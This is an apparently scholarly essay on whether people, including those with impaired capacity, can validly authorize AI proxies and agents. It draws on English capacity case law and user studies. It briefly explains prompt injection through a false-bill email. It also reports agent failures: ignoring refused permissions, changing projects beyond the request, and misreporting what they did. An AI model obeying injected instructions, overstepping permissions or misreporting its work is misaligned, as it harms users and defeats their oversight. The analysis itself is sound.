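Researchers in Singapore have come closest to offering people an AI as a proxy. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, describes their prototype, ACPAgent. ACP stands for advance care planning, in which people record what treatment they would want if they could no longer say. The prototype ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and decided only whether the user should receive cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped.

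Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 took part in four workshops. They were mostly well educated and had personal or family experience of serious illness. Six of them could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy. The researchers did not assess participants' decision-making capacity or recruit people with dementia, so the study shows how presumably capable adults respond to an AI proxy, but not whether someone who has lost the capacity to decide could still appoint one.

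Each participant first told ACPAgent which daily activities mattered to them, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five situations that mostly grew bleaker: a treatable infection, incurable cancer with one or two years to live, being bedbound after chemotherapy, being dependent in a nursing home while costs mounted, and being weeks from death while relatives disagreed about CPR. In each, participants made their own choice before seeing ACPAgent's choice and its reasons, then said whether they agreed and what it should consider next time. The program added these answers to its instructions for the next round, so the "training" gave the model more information but did not change the model itself.

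Participants said they agreed with ACPAgent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 87 percent. In nine of the 65, ACPAgent had chosen the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant accepted its answer after reading the reasons. Its choice matched the participant's in the other 56, or 75 percent of all decisions, so the 87 percent figure overstates how well ACPAgent predicted their choices.

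Sim and colleagues treat the nine reversals as a sign that people and machine influenced each other. That may be harmless in a planning exercise, since people are allowed to change their minds when they hear a good argument. It is more worrying in a proxy, which is supposed to represent what the principal wants. This one sometimes changed what the principal wanted, within minutes, on a question of life and death. Moye and colleagues would have a clinician ask more questions if a patient's choice of agent shifted after a visit from a candidate, and an AI proxy is present for the whole conversation in which its user decides how far to trust it.

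Participants differed considerably in what they would hand over to ACPAgent. One woman preferred it to relatives who might want to keep her alive whatever happened, and to doctors, who she believed had to attempt resuscitation. Another participant hoped it would make sure her family followed the wishes she had expressed with a clear mind. A widow wanted to spare her children guilt over how she died, and someone else in her group suggested that ACPAgent could act as an independent recommender so that the decision did not fall on them. Some liked that it helped them put into words what they already felt.

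Others set firm limits on ACPAgent's role. One man said of decisions about life support that "the bot cannot make it", although he had agreed with ACPAgent in four of the five situations. Another trusted only a doctor. One woman trusted ACPAgent because she had trained it herself, but still wanted another person to witness the process. One man expected that doctors would still ask the family, whatever the patient had recorded, because relatives might want closure. Another participant liked the idea of a companion that would learn as she aged, but worried about continual learning and preferred the stability of existing legal documents.

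Two men found ACPAgent too compliant, and one of them wished it had challenged him. Participants also asked for information that nobody could supply, such as how much they personally would suffer. Sim and colleagues conclude that the most workable role for such an AI in the next five to ten years is as an advocate that would repeat and defend a person's recorded values but leave the decision to people.

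The study has obvious limits, many of them acknowledged in the paper. The situations were simplified, each person attended a single session, and nobody could question or edit the program's reasoning. Telling people that they were training a personal agent may have raised their trust in it. Nobody's treatment depended on the answers. In Singapore, advance care plans do not bind doctors, who must consider the patient's best interests even when a legally appointed proxy gives instructions about resuscitation.

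Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014 that hospitals estimate what an incapacitated patient would want from the stated preferences of similar people. Such a statistical predictor needs no appointment. It gives a probability to whoever is deciding, and the patient need not understand it or know of it. Its main attraction is accuracy, because relatives are often wrong. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68 percent of the time, and Sim and colleagues likewise put proxies' errors at about a third of cases. ACPAgent, which was given each participant's goals and trade-offs, matched 56 of 75 decisions, or 75 percent. Giving all 15 participants the most common answer to each situation would have matched 53. That rule relies on hindsight and the sample is tiny, but the result gives no strong reason to think that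 the personal training did much. Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 to combine statistical prediction with personal training by training a language model on a patient's own writings, so that it predicts the individual's preferences rather than the group's. However accurate a predictor is, only an appointment can settle who has the authority to act on its prediction.

### Does the lower standard apply to an AI agent?

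Health care proxy statutes do not allow for an AI. As Albany Law School explains, New York lets an adult authorize "a person" to decide, and Vermont's definition refers to another individual. But people can already authorize AI agents to pay bills, answer letters and book travel, and no proxy statute governs whether they had the capacity to do so. Whether the lower standard for choosing a proxy suits these authorizations depends on whether the reasons for it still hold when the proxy is software.

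One of those reasons is long acquaintance. A father knows his daughter from decades of ordinary life, including times when she made sacrifices to help him. A user may have worked with an agent for a few months. But those months can leave a better record than memory, because the user can look up every bill the agent paid and count the mistakes, which hardly anyone could do for a daughter. One of Sim and colleagues' participants said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested the agent, which is a sensible rule for anybody.

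But such a record covers only what the agent has already done. A year of correctly paid bills is good evidence about the next bill, but much weaker evidence about how the agent will respond to a fraudulent invoice or what it will do once it also has access to the user's savings. People can generalize more safely from a daughter's conduct because they know a great deal about how consistent people's characters are across situations. The developer may also replace the model behind the agent while keeping the agent's name. An assessor following Utah's rules would then have no clear answer to whether the user had wanted the same agent over time.

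Being familiar with an AI helps people with Alzheimer's least. Their capacity to appoint a proxy survives largely because it relies on old memories, and any experience they have with an AI agent is likely to be recent.

A user's reason for choosing an AI can be just as short as a reason for choosing a relative, such as "It has always done what I told it" or "My son set it up for me." The first is a reason to trust the agent only with tasks the user can specify. The second is a reason to trust the son, so an assessor might do better to ask whether the user wants to appoint him and let him use the agent.

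Supporters of the lower standard can argue that users can write down what the agent should do and must never do, and that a program may follow a page of instructions more faithfully than a tired relative. This is an advantage for a capable user, but it does not support a lower standard of capacity, because the law and the clinical literature expect more capacity for written instructions than for other parts of advance planning. Under the Utah statute that Spectrum Institute reproduces, an adult who lacks the capacity to make health care decisions may still be able to appoint an agent, but cannot give a directive about treatment. The more instructions an AI needs, the more its appointment resembles a living will. Simple limits are an exception. Nearly anyone can understand a spending cap of 50 dollars a week, and the cap also reduces the harm that a misunderstanding could do.

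A human proxy is also part of the principal's life. A daughter already knows that her father would rather lose money than sell his wife's piano. She will have to live with her decisions, explain them to her brothers, and perhaps answer for them in court. Because she knows him and will bear the consequences, her father can appoint her without thinking through the decisions she might face.

Language models have learned a lot about pianos and widowers from text, and may guess a patient's wishes correctly. Relatives share the patient's world, but they often misjudge what the patient wants. Some participants in Singapore saw an AI's lack of emotion as a merit, and an AI doesn't stand to inherit the patient's house. But its developer may have its own interests, and one participant said his trust would depend on who owned and ran the bot. An AI's errors are also likely to differ from a relative's.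 A daughter who gets her father's wishes wrong usually does something he could have imagined her doing. An agent may take an instruction literally in a way that no relative would, and a user who can't imagine that error can't consider it when deciding what to delegate.

People can appoint strangers who know little about their lives to manage their affairs, such as a solicitor who acts as attorney for their property. Professional rules, insurance and the threat of being struck off then provide some of the protection that affection provides in a family. This suggests that a lower standard of capacity could be reasonable for appointing an AI agent, even one without a relative's closeness to the user. The agent would need comparable safeguards, so that a user who understood little would still be fairly safe.

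The strongest argument for applying the lower standard to AI agents is that their authority is easy to revoke. Appel reports that the case for leniency is especially strong if the patient can revoke the document at any time and if any disagreement between patient and agent ends the agent's authority. Withdrawing permission from a program can take a few seconds and hurts nobody's feelings. Most people who authorize AI agents are also well enough to supervise them and stop them if they start to do something foolish, whereas a health care proxy normally takes over when the patient can no longer supervise.

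But a user can stop only what they notice in time. A doctor asks a health care proxy about a treatment before giving it, so a patient who still has views has a chance to object. An AI agent with standing authority, meaning permission that covers many future actions, may send 40 messages before its user looks at the screen, and ending its authority does not unsend them. Easy withdrawal therefore justifies a lower standard for actions that the user can reverse or that wait for approval, but does little to justify it for other actions. *Re K, Re F* supports this conclusion. Hoffmann accepted donors who would be unable to revoke their powers on their own, but they had to understand that fact, and a court could supervise the attorney, which nobody does for users of AI agents.

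A patient who has lost capacity will have somebody else decide for her whether or not she appoints a proxy, which is much of the reason for not setting the standard for appointing one too high. A healthy person who doesn't authorize an AI agent can usually do the task herself or leave it undone. Refusing to recognize her authorization would only inconvenience her, so the argument from necessity mostly doesn't apply. It does apply to people who can't manage alone and have nobody to ask, like the participants who could not name a trusted proxy. Under Appel's scheme, their choice of an AI would not displace a relative they had chosen earlier, whereas a woman who replaced her sister with a chatbot, with nothing to explain the change, would call for the closest scrutiny.

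These points support a lower standard for only some appointments of AI agents. A man with mild Alzheimer's who lives alone might, for example, let an agent reorder the same groceries each week, up to a fixed amount, from a shop that accepts returns. He has seen it do this, he can say why he wants it, and he would lose little from a mistake. It would be unreasonable to require him to understand more than what the agent orders, how much it can spend and how to stop it. If he then gives the agent control of his bank account, his experience with the groceries will give him almost no idea of what may follow. He would need at least the kind of understanding that Hoffmann required of donors: that the agent could do with his money whatever he could do himself, that it would carry on when he was not watching, and that he might be unable to get the money back.

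## What an English court said a person must understand to use the internet

Before Hoffmann could decide *Re K, Re F*, he had to work out what the donors needed to understand. No English judge appears to have done this for people who authorize AI agents. The nearest model is *Re A* (2019), in which Mr Justice Cobb, in the Court of Protection, listed six things a person must be able to understand to decide about using the internet. With some changes, his method also works for a decision to use an agent that reads email and pays bills.

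### The facts of Re A and Re B

A, a 21-year-old man with a learning disability, lived in supported accommodation. UK Human Rights Blog's *Mental capacity for handling the internet* (2019) reports that his parents discovered he was sharing intimate pictures of himself on Facebook. He also searched compulsively for pornography, some of it illegal. After staff took away his device in 2017, he got hold of a staff member's phone, visited more than 150 extreme sites in a short time, and sent messages to a man who had allegedly raped him.

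A partly understood that his pictures could reach strangers, and knew a little about privacy settings. He could not understand that people online might disguise who they were to take advantage of him. People had tried to teach him these things without success, and Cobb found that he lacked capacity to use the internet. Garden Court Chambers' *Re A*, a barrister's summary, describes the arrangements Cobb approved. A could use one of the care provider's iPads for a limited period each day under some supervision, and he had a phone that could not go online.

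On the same day, Cobb decided the case of a woman known as B. She was 31, had learning difficulties, and had sent intimate photographs and her address to men she did not know. According to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *B v A Local Authority [2019] EWCA Civ 913* (2019), she wanted to live with a 71-year-old convicted sex offender and start a family with him. Cobb made only an interim finding that she lacked capacity to use social media, so that people could first try to help her gain that capacity.

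### Why the court treated internet use as a separate decision

Cobb held that the decision to use the internet is separate from decisions about care or about contact with other people. Otherwise, someone who could not make decisions about contact might have lost the internet as well, and Cobb thought the internet especially important to disabled people. He also noted that it leaves a lot of room for dangers such as grooming and exploitation, which may be less apparent when people meet in person. But he did not divide internet use further, because it would be impractical to assess social media separately from entertainment or looking things up.

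*Re A* (2019), a commentary from barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, points out that how a court defines a decision and the information relevant to it can radically affect whether the law respects a person's choice. Had the court defined the decision as "using computers", A would have lost more than he did. Similarly, an assessor who asks whether someone can "use AI" will get a less useful answer than one who asks whether they can decide to let a particular agent pay their bills.

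### The six facts, and what Cobb left out

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, social media and the internet* reproduces Cobb's list. In substance, a person must be able to understand, retain, and use or weigh the following:

- Anything they share online may reach strangers, and they may neither know about it nor be able to stop it.
- Some sites have privacy and location settings that limit sharing.
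- Rude or offensive material that they share may upset other people.
- People they meet online may lie about who they are, and a "friend" may not be friendly.
- Some of those people may want to exploit or harm them.
- Looking at or sharing extremely rude or offensive material may be a crime and get them into trouble with the police.

Earlier judgments had limited capacity tests to the "salient" facts. Each additional fact makes a test harder to pass, and Cobb was conscious that failing would severely restrict a person's freedom. He therefore required a person to know that privacy settings exist and to be able to decide, with support, whether to use them, but not to know how they work.

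He also left out the risk that internet use becomes addictive or distorts a person's view of relationships. He accepted that the risk was real, but many people with capacity never consider it or do not care about it, so requiring A to weigh it would have held A to a higher standard than other people.

The Official Solicitor, who represented B because she could not conduct the case herself, appealed. Doughty Street Chambers' *Internet use, sexual relations and residence* reports an objection to including offence to others and trouble with the police in the list of what a person must understand. The Court of Appeal dismissed this part of the appeal because nobody disputed the finding that B lacked capacity, only the reasoning behind it. But the court added that any such list is guidance, which assessors should adapt to the facts of each case, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Sex, social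 media and 'silos'* explains.

The Court of Appeal also found that Cobb had divided B's decisions too finely. He had concluded that she could decide where to live, even if she chose to live with someone who plainly would not care for her properly, but could not decide what care she needed. He had called such results artificial but thought the law required them. The Court of Appeal agreed with the local authority that he had treated the decisions as separate "silos" and left out consequences that mattered to the choice of home.

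Later judges have kept Cobb's approach. Hilder (2026), in *XY, Re*, considered a 29-year-old man whose parents and brothers had been given power by the court to decide whether he took part in particular leisure or social activities. The family argued that this power covered his internet use. Hilder held that it did not, because Cobb had made internet use a separate decision. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers now collect lists of this kind for social workers and clinicians in their *Mental Capacity Guidance Note* (2026).

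### Consequences for other people

Two of Cobb's six facts concern harm or offence that the user might cause. The UK Supreme Court's decision in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021) is now the authority for including such facts. JB was an autistic man who wanted to begin sexual relationships with women. Expert evidence suggested that, because of his autism, he could not understand or weigh the fact that a partner must consent. His representatives argued that including this fact in the test would turn a law meant to benefit him into one meant to protect the public.

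The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. The Act refers to the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision without limiting them to consequences for the person who makes it. JB therefore had to be able to understand that a partner must be capable of consenting and must keep consenting throughout the sexual activity.

Lord Stephens, who gave the judgment, also said that a court must not require someone with a possible impairment to envisage more consequences than people of full capacity do (quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v JB*). JB did not have to know the criminal law on consent in any detail, because most people decide whether to have sex without that knowledge.

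*JB* is in some tension with Cobb's reasons for leaving out addiction. Cobb looked at what capable people actually think about, while the judges in *JB* relied partly on what everyone *must* think about before having sex, whether or not they do. The two approaches will usually produce similar lists for a familiar activity, but they may not for a new technology, because most users may never have heard of a danger they would certainly want to know about.

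### A list for an agent that handles email and bills

Suppose a woman wants an AI agent to read her email, reply to it, and pay her bills up to £200 a month. A fact should go on her list only if someone who did not grasp it would be mistaken about what she was agreeing to. Most adults should also be able to grasp it after a short explanation, or the list would violate inclusivity. Six facts seem to meet both conditions:

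1. The agent can read everything in your mailbox, including old messages and things other people told you in confidence.
2. It will answer people in your name, and pay bills up to the limit, without asking you each time.
3. You cannot take back an email it has sent, and you may not get back money it has paid.
4. It can make mistakes, and a stranger can trick it by sending you an email.
5. If something goes wrong, you may be the one who loses money, and other people may suffer too.
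6. You can stop it, and this is how.

The extent of the agent's access belongs on the list because a mailbox usually holds far more than the user has in mind. She may be thinking of the gas bill, but the agent can also read her hospital letters and her sister's messages about a divorce. The sister has not agreed to this, and after *JB* the possible harm to her counts too. The user does not need to remember what every folder contains, but she must understand that the agent can read all of it.

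She must know that the agent will act without asking. If she believes she will see each reply before it goes out, she has agreed to have replies drafted, not to give the agent standing authority. A short statement of what an agent may do is also easier to understand than a list of exceptions. XY's relatives had argued that they could make any welfare decision that the order and the Act did not exclude. Hilder rejected this partly because nobody can imagine and list every matter that would need excluding. A user who lets an agent do "anything except" certain things faces the same difficulty.

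The point about irreversibility is close to Cobb's warning about pictures that spread beyond the sender's control. If her bank held each payment for a day, or the agent only drafted replies, an assessor could explain this point more briefly.

The fact most open to objection is that the agent can be tricked, because many capable users probably never consider it. In the usual method, called prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a message or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, lists such attacks among the threats users face as they give agents more permissions. Cobb required people to know that strangers online may lie to them. Someone who knows this may spot a false bill herself, but her caution won't protect her if the agent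 reads and pays it. She therefore needs to know that the agent can be fooled, but she doesn't need to know how it is done.

Who bears the loss is a complicated legal question. Jenkins and colleagues describe agents that combine a model, add-on tools, stored information about the user and outside services, often from different suppliers, which makes it hard to establish who should be held responsible for a mistake. Hardly any user could work this out in advance, so it is enough for her to understand that she might not get her money back. She should also know that the £200 limit applies each month and does not limit the harm from a badly judged email.

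Finally, she must know that she can stop the agent. Following Cobb's treatment of privacy settings, it would be enough if she knew when she wanted it stopped and could ask her son to do it, even if she couldn't find the control unaided.

The user does not need to know how a language model produces text, how engineers trained it or what prompt injection is called. Ms. A knew how such systems work, and that knowledge did not prevent her delusion about one. The user also does not need exact error rates, which few people could use in such a decision. By Cobb's reasoning about addiction, the list should also leave out the risk that she will come to depend on the agent and lose the habit of checking her bills. That risk may turn out to be serious, but people accept it whenever they set up a direct debit, usually without weighing it.

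An assessor would need to adapt the list to the user. A solicitor would have to understand what access to her mailbox means for her clients. If a man already has trouble managing money, the assessor would have to ask whether he understands that paying one bill leaves less for the others. *Re K, Re F* shows that people can validly hand over affairs they cannot manage themselves, so his trouble with money does not by itself show that he lacks capacity to authorize an AI. But an assessor who ignored his finances altogether would repeat the mistake the Court of Appeal found in B's case.

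### Three people who give the same wrong answer

In a hypothetical example, an assessor asks Ruth, Owen and Martin what might happen if a stranger emailed their agent a false electricity bill. All three reply that nothing would happen, because the agent pays only real bills.

Ruth set up her agent by pressing "continue" on a series of screens, none of which mentioned false bills, so her answer shows only what she has not heard. The Court of Appeal, discussing B's knowledge of sexual health, said that an assessment is "not a general knowledge test". An assessment should establish whether the person can understand the facts when somebody explains them. The psychiatrist accepted that she had not asked B about condoms, and the judges noted a possible breach of the duty to help B, though they made no finding on it. The assessor should tell Ruth about false bills and ask again.

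Owen's provider did tell him in its terms that the agent "may exhibit susceptibility to adversarial instructions embedded in untrusted third-party content", but he read the sentence twice and gave up. According to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody may find him incapable until he has had an explanation suited to his circumstances. Cobb worded his list with this in mind, choosing "rude or offensive" because people with learning disabilities could easily understand that it covered insults as well as pornography. If somebody tells Owen that a stranger can write an email that tricks the agent into sending the stranger money, Owen will probably answer correctly.

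AI may help to produce such explanations. Legal Futures' *Court simplifies ruling for parents with learning difficulties in AI first* reports that a family judge, Her Honour Judge Hesford, used an AI program to write two simpler versions of a judgment for parents with severe learning difficulties. For medical consent, *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) proposes that a language model answer a patient's questions at length and report any apparent gaps in understanding to a doctor, who talks to the patient and confirms consent. The paper also cites research in which people rated their own understanding more highly when they believed they had access to experts on the subject. Owen might likewise feel he understands his agent because a chatbot is always available to explain it, so the assessor should ask him to describe the danger in his own words rather than ask whether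 it is clear.

Martin has a brain injury. The assessor explains false bills in plain words, shows him one next to a real one, and tries again on a morning when he is rested. Forgetting the explanation by the evening would not count against him, but Martin sometimes forgets it before he can answer. When he can repeat it, he immediately says that he will raise the limit to £2,000 because the agent would never pay a false bill. After several attempts, the assessor has grounds to think that he cannot retain the information, or cannot use it.

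Only Martin may lack capacity, and the assessor still has to show that his brain injury is the reason. Lord Stephens held in *JB* that this question comes second, after establishing that the person cannot make the decision. The government's Code of Practice, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* describes as unrevised since 2007, puts the diagnosis first. An assessor who followed that order might treat Martin's wrong answer as a symptom of his injury, even though Ruth and Owen, who have no injury, gave the same answer.

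A judge might also want to know how Martin manages in practice. In *Re AA*, Keehan (2021) considered a 20-year-old man with autism and an attachment disorder who had sent a naked photograph to a man he met online. A psychiatrist thought AA lacked capacity because he could recognise a danger in one situation but miss it in another. But when the other man demanded more explicit pictures, AA had ended the relationship and blocked him, and there was no evidence of further risky behaviour online in the following months. Keehan therefore found too little evidence of incapacity. Similarly, Martin could try an agent that has a £10 limit and needs his approval for every payment. If he learns to reject false bills, that should count for more than his performance in the interview.

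The line between never having been taught and being unable to learn is not always clear. One issue in Gollop's judgment about a profoundly deaf man in his fifties, known as Tony, was how deprivation had affected his mental development. Everyone involved agreed that he lacked capacity to make decisions about the internet. In such a case, a lack of early teaching may contribute to a lasting impairment that one clear explanation can't remedy.

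Ruth and Owen still have capacity, but neither has yet made an informed choice. A doctor who failed to explain an operation could not defend himself by saying that the patient could have understood it. Whoever should have explained the agent to Ruth and Owen is at fault, and the remedy is a better explanation.

### When the provider cannot state the facts

The provider may be unable to give a figure for how often its agent fails. Suppose Ruth, now that she knows about false bills, asks how often one fools the agent, and the company replies that it does not know. It may never have tested this, in which case it can find out. But a reliable figure may be hard to get even with testing. Jenkins and colleagues note that agents do not behave the same way every time, and that they act differently when linked to other agents than when tested alone. Another company may hold the records that would show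 what went wrong. An update to the agent may also make a previously accurate figure wrong.

Ruth cannot fail a test of understanding just because she doesn't know how often strangers will succeed in tricking the company's agent, since nobody knows that. The unknown rate is still relevant to her capacity. The Act covers only reasonably foreseeable consequences, and the company can foresee that strangers will try to trick its agent and that some will succeed, even though it cannot say how many. Ruth should therefore be told that the rate is unknown, which is easy to understand. People who volunteer for the first trial of a drug accept a risk of this kind, and nobody thinks they lack capacity because the researchers cannot tell them how large it is.

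Ruth can make a sensible decision on that basis only if somebody can at least limit the damage. For the bills, the company can tell her that the agent will never pay out more than £200 a month, provided the limit works outside the agent and a trick cannot change it. She can then decide whether she could bear to lose that much. Email has no such limit, because she could lose a friend or a job over a single reply that discloses the wrong thing. The company could instead have the agent draft replies and wait for her to read and approve them.

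If the company turns on automatic replies anyway, Ruth still has the capacity to accept them. Capacity law protects her right to make that choice, but it does not require the company to find out what she is choosing. This gap grows much wider when AI developers delegate research to systems that outperform them.

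## What ordinary users know about the agents they authorize

No known study has tested real users on the six facts about an email agent. The closest are several studies from 2026 that asked people who use agents what they understand, what they expect and what they wish had gone differently. Many of the participants were programmers or computer science students, who probably know more about agents than most people who might let one read their email. If they lack a fact, other users probably lack it too.

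### What programmers say they understand

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The participants used agents such as Claude Code, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In the survey, 73.0 percent said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, 24.3 percent said they partly understood it, and 0.9 percent said they did not understand it at all. But almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding.

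Survey respondents picked an option from a list, while interviewees usually talked for at least half an hour, so the gap between the two groups does not measure overconfidence. Salerno and colleagues warn that people usually overestimate their understanding.

Another survey answer fits that warning. About 63 percent of respondents doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Given the totals for each answer, at least 41 of the 115 respondents must have both had such doubts and claimed full understanding. The two answers can be consistent, since someone may understand very well how agents tend to behave, including that their reports are unreliable, and still not know what a particular agent has done.

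Several interviewees lacked facts about what their agents were doing, and they had no easy way to find out what sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts and directs) were doing. Nothing suggests that they would have failed to understand an explanation. One understood only the output and "observable things". Another said that nobody can really perceive what sub-agents are doing or what instructions they are using. A third read permission requests closely but had still approved one action and got a different one.

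They did not need all of the missing facts. By Cobb's reasoning about privacy settings, a user need not know how an agent chooses its next step. Other gaps do bear on the list. One practitioner asked an agent to change a single project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. The practitioner had probably not realised that the permission, not the request, would determine what the agent could change. The interviewee who read requests closely once refused several, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. This person could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals, which is a problem for anyone who needs to know how to stop an agent.

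Records would fill some of these gaps, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that only 20 percent of developers logged or audited what their agents did. Of the 107 Salerno respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 59 percent would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information. People who do give it access may simply have less to hide, so the figure is little evidence about their capacity. It does suggest that people who know these tools care how much access an agent has.

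### Predictions checked against results

A better test of understanding is to ask people what an agent will do and then check whether they were right. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) came close to this in *SWE-WhatIf*, a study of 16 users of coding agents. Each user supplied a recording of a past session, which the researchers used to simulate that user and replay part of the session with three different agents. Participants predicted how the agents would rank, read the replays without knowing which agent was which, and ranked the agents again. Fourteen of the 16 changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice.

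These predictions were about as accurate as random guesses. With three agents, a random guess gets first place right one time in three and the whole order right one time in six. Among 16 people, chance alone would therefore produce about five correct predictions of first place and three of the whole order. The participants made six and two, respectively. But their second ranking is a weak standard for judging the predictions, because it rested on at most three turns per agent. Participants also said that only 49 percent of the simulated replies sounded like them. The most common lesson they drew was that a smaller, cheaper model would have been enough, so for many of them the mistake was more about value for money than danger.

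In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, and then to write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, with a cash bonus at stake. One AI delegate received only the instructions, and another received only the 13 choices. The participants then made 13 new choices themselves. The delegate with the instructions matched 71 percent of these, and the one with the earlier choices matched 74 percent. An AI that knew nothing about the person matched 65 percent, so the written instructions added only 6 percentage points.

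Before making the new choices, participants had to pick one of the two delegates, and 82 percent picked the one they expected to do at least as well as the other. But when one delegate was more accurate, only 56 percent had picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. The delegates were close in accuracy, which made the better one hard to identify. Participants also stated their expectations after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit their choice.

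The participants' reasoning looks sound in this experiment, because they mostly chose the delegate they believed in, but their beliefs were mistaken. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found the same link between belief and delegation in 240 people who did three tasks of ten questions each. For each question, participants either answered it themselves or let an AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel plans and 90 percent on questions about pictures.

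Belief in the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether people handed a question over to it. In a statistical model that included both this belief and self-confidence, going from no belief in the AI to complete belief multiplied the odds of handing over by nearly seven, while going from no self-confidence to complete self-confidence divided them by nearly five. People were comparing the AI's ability with their own, which is a sensible way to decide.

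However, people changed their beliefs less than the evidence justified. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a new piece of evidence justifies. Suppose a woman expects the AI to be right half the time, and holds this view as firmly as if she had already seen four answers. One correct answer should raise her estimate by (1 − 0.5) / (4 + 1), or 0.1, to 60 percent. Biswas and colleagues found that people changed their estimates by only about half as much as the rule requires, so she would end up near 55 percent. People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy on the two was unrelated. Every ten extra percentage points in their estimate at the end of one task added about three at the start of the next.

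A user who has watched an agent write good emails may therefore expect too much of it when it starts paying bills. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because "delegation" meant accepting an answer, not letting an agent act. Participants also learned the truth after every question, which users of real agents often do not, so real users' beliefs may be less accurate. These errors do not amount to incapacity. Ordinary adults revise their beliefs too slowly about many things, and a test that failed them for it would violate inclusivity.

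Better tools can improve users' understanding. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compared what programmers believed about their code with what the code did. One participant wrote that unrelated users could "see nothing", but the code lacked a check and let them open a PDF. Participants' beliefs were significantly more accurate when they used Aporia, the tool under test. Like Owen with his provider's terms, they could understand more when the facts were presented well.

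### Regret after the email has gone

People can also know a fact and fail to apply it to themselves. Among users of agents, the likeliest sign of this is regret. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied 20 computer science undergraduates using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send messages, edit files and run commands. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. They did five tasks in a fixed order:

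1. finding a payment deadline in a folder of documents
2. writing and sending an email to a professor
3. comparing internship offers
4. planning a two-day schedule
5. checking which file to submit as a final assignment

After each task, the students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 on the email task, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 on the other tasks, and their trust was 3.10, compared with at least 3.80 elsewhere. They rated the email task fairly successful, at 3.70, but all 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without checking first, even though the task was to send it. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that users accept the work as competent but wish the agent had asked before going ahead.

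The evidence does not quite support the name. None of the seven ratings measured regret, and the students raised their objections when asked for the most confusing or risky aspect of the task, which invites complaints. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the discontent may have been about the result. The tasks always came in the same order, so the email was always the agent's first irreversible action. Still, all 20 students gave the same answer to an open question, which is unusual, and they did so even though they knew the email had only reached a test account.

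The implications for capacity depend on what each student knew before the agent sent the email. Some probably expected to see a draft first. They didn't know that the agent acts without asking each time, a fact that belongs on the list.

One student, P18, did know that the agent would send the email, and surely knew that a sent email cannot be taken back. P18 admitted having told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought a guardrail should have stopped it, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." P18 seems not to have considered that this particular email might need another look. This is the clearest case in these studies of someone who had the facts and did not apply them.

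Other students may have thought about all this, sent the email anyway, and only later changed their minds and felt uneasy. Patients sometimes regret operations too, but that does not show they lacked capacity when they agreed.

The researchers asked for comments only after each task, so nobody can say how many students were in each position. An assessor could find out by asking two questions beforehand: "What will happen when you press Enter?" and "Would you like to read it first?" A student who expects to see a draft doesn't know that pressing Enter will send the email. One who knows this but answers the second question with "Oh, yes, of course" had not applied what they knew. A student who says no and later regrets it has changed their mind.

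Even P18's lapse is not a failure of appreciation by Grisso and Appelbaum's conditions, which require an irrational belief that results from impaired thinking or emotion. P18 apparently believed nothing false. The lapse would count only under Buchanan and Brock's richer reading, which requires a person to imagine living with the result. By that standard, most of these 20 students might have lacked the capacity to have an email sent to a professor. That is a good reason to add a preview before sending, but not to treat the authorization as invalid.

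People may also act less cautiously than their stated views suggest. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) logged the behaviour of 73 undergraduates on 16 tasks in a web application, and gave 50 of them an AI assistant. Those students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, the same as for looking something up and more than the 0.25 for updating a record, though the differences were not statistically significant. If they had applied what they knew about irreversible actions, they might have used the assistant less for deletions. About half of the variation in use came from differences between people, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* likewise found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities.

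This is weak evidence that people ignore risk. Dizon and colleagues call the result inconclusive, because a count of messages does not measure how carefully someone worded a request. The records were also part of an experiment, so the students had little to lose by deleting them. The students with OpenClaw were rating something they had just watched an agent do, which may have made the risk clearer to them than a list of tasks did.

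### What experienced users do when an agent lets them down

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts and used a language model to find those in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 4,367 such posts and sorted the failures into 23 kinds. The most common were continuing to run without making progress (15 percent of the reported failures), ignoring an explicit instruction (13 percent), departing from the expected course or plan (12 percent) and misreporting what the agent had done (10 percent). People tend to post when something has annoyed them, so these figures do not show how often agents fail.

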